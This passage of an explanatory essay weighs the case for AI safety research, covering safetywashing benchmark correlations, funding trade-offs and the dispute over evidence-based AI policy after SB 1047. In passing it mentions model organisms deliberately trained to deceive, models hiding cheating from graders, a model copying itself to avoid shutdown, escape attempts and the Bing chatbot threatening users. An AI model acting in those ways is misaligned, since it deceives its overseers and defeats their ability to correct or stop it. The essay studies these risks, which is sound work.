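The objection is strongest against research that depends on the details of a particular model. An engineer who patches a quirk of one chatbot may find that the next model doesn't have it. The objection is weaker against measurement, containment and theory. Barnes didn't need an AI model to find the flaw in debate. A sealed test environment will be useful for any agent that could reach the internet.

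Engineers in other fields also study failures that haven't happened. Song and colleagues recommend the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers, who trace how a failure in one part could spread to others and estimate how likely each step is. According to a history of environmental science quoted by Casper and colleagues, early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The predictions prompted people to look for the damage, and they found evidence of it.

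Comparisons with nuclear power and ozone depletion are imperfect because nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor, and chemists could test in a laboratory how gases destroy ozone. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a network learns in training. Model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a fault such as deception, partly make up for this by letting researchers study the fault in a system they can examine. But a fault that arises by itself in a much more capable model may be harder to find than one researchers put there. Early work can probably produce better tools and rule out methods that don't work, but it is less likely to prove that superintelligence will be safe.

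### When safety research speeds up AI, or only looks like safety

Safety research can make AI more dangerous if it helps companies build stronger models sooner. Suppose a new training method makes models follow instructions better. The models are less likely to misunderstand their users, but they are also more useful, so companies sell more of them and train the next generation earlier. If other safety work has a year less to catch up, the total risk could rise.

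It can also be hard to tell whether a company has made its models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they combined the results of each of 26 chat models on 12 tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, into a single capability score. They then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also ranked highest on popular safety tests.

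Models' scores on two alignment tests tended to rise with their general capability. MT-Bench, which uses AI models to grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The average correlation among the capability tests was 67.5%. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model.

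This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward companies for progress on safety, but it doesn't show that alignment research is useless. Both tests measure which answers people or AI graders prefer, and neither would reveal a model that hides its cheating. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current systems.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety test should report how closely its scores track models' general capability. Funders could go further and favour research that improves safety much more than capability. This is possible, since some methods have made models harder to trick without making them generally smarter. But funders would have to keep checking, because it is hard to tell in advance which tests will measure something separate from capability, and a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good.

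A safety result can be correct even if the company that produced it uses it for publicity. A company may well point to its safety team when it wants to avoid regulation, and critics are right to be suspicious. That is a reason for governments and independent funders to pay for some of the research, and for outsiders to repeat the important experiments.

### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

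The test Δp × L > C shows whether a programme is better than nothing. Critics who care about biased decisions or scams can reasonably ask whether the programme is the best use of the money, which the test doesn't show.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the $100 billion programme breaks even if it prevents 10,000 deaths on average. But if a government could instead save lives for $1 million each by making roads safer or preventing disease, the research would have to prevent 100,000 deaths on average to do as well. That means removing about 3% of a 1% risk, rather than 0.3% of it, and nobody can say with confidence that current research would achieve this.

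The choice between addressing present harms and extreme risks matters less when the same work serves both purposes. Independent testers can check a system for both racial bias and hacking ability, and an incident-reporting system can record both fraud and escape attempts by an AI. But some research mainly concerns extreme risk, such as theoretical work on whether a self-improving system would keep its goals, and it competes for money with work on present harms. Its supporters have to justify it by the size of the possible loss, because they have no measured results yet.

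If AI companies paid for safety research out of what they now spend on making models more powerful, nobody would have to cut a programme against fraud or discrimination to fund it.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to oppose the bill, partly because there was little evidence of the disasters it aimed to prevent.

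In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because laws made without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

They support early research and want spending on the study of AI risks, including extreme ones, to grow as AI becomes more capable. They also want researchers to develop safer kinds of AI, and to set up an early-warning system as soon as possible. Narayanan was one of the authors, and so was Dawn Song, who helped plan the Singapore Consensus.

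The researchers' most practical idea is to decide in advance how to respond to possible findings. A government might decide now, for example, that if independent testers find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, its developer must keep it off the internet. People can agree on that response even if they disagree about whether it will ever be needed.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise businesses not to write down the dangers their staff notice, because a court might see the document later. Unless a law requires companies to keep such records, some of the evidence will never exist.

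"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes rules about what companies may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient limits what a company can sell, while a nutrition label only tells people what the food contains. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone bans, but argues that it is a reason to hurry with labels, because labels produce information. Its 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for studying AI.

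They also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 17 authors they criticise had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the original article didn't disclose these ties.

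The undisclosed ties are a fair criticism, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. The history is also selective, because it cites tobacco and climate change, where the warnings were right, and omits the Y2K bug, which would make waiting look better. Still, the tobacco case shows that an industry can keep asking for more proof indefinitely, so anyone who asks for more evidence should say how much would be enough. The blueprint would specify that, but nobody has written it.

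Since then the two sides have moved closer. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which counts predictions and modelling as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a later article by many of the same authors, who want governments to help scientists reach consensus, including about what remains uncertain.

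The main remaining disagreement is about what governments can require before the research is done. Bommasani and colleagues want more study of which models a disclosure law should cover, since existing laws set thresholds by the amount of computing power used in training, and no solid evidence supports those thresholds. Casper and colleagues would use the imperfect thresholds now. They have the better argument, at least for simple duties such as registration and incident reports. If a government sets the threshold too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork until it corrects the mistake. A mistaken halt to AI development could delay medical progress by years, so it is reasonable to ask for much stronger evidence before imposing one.
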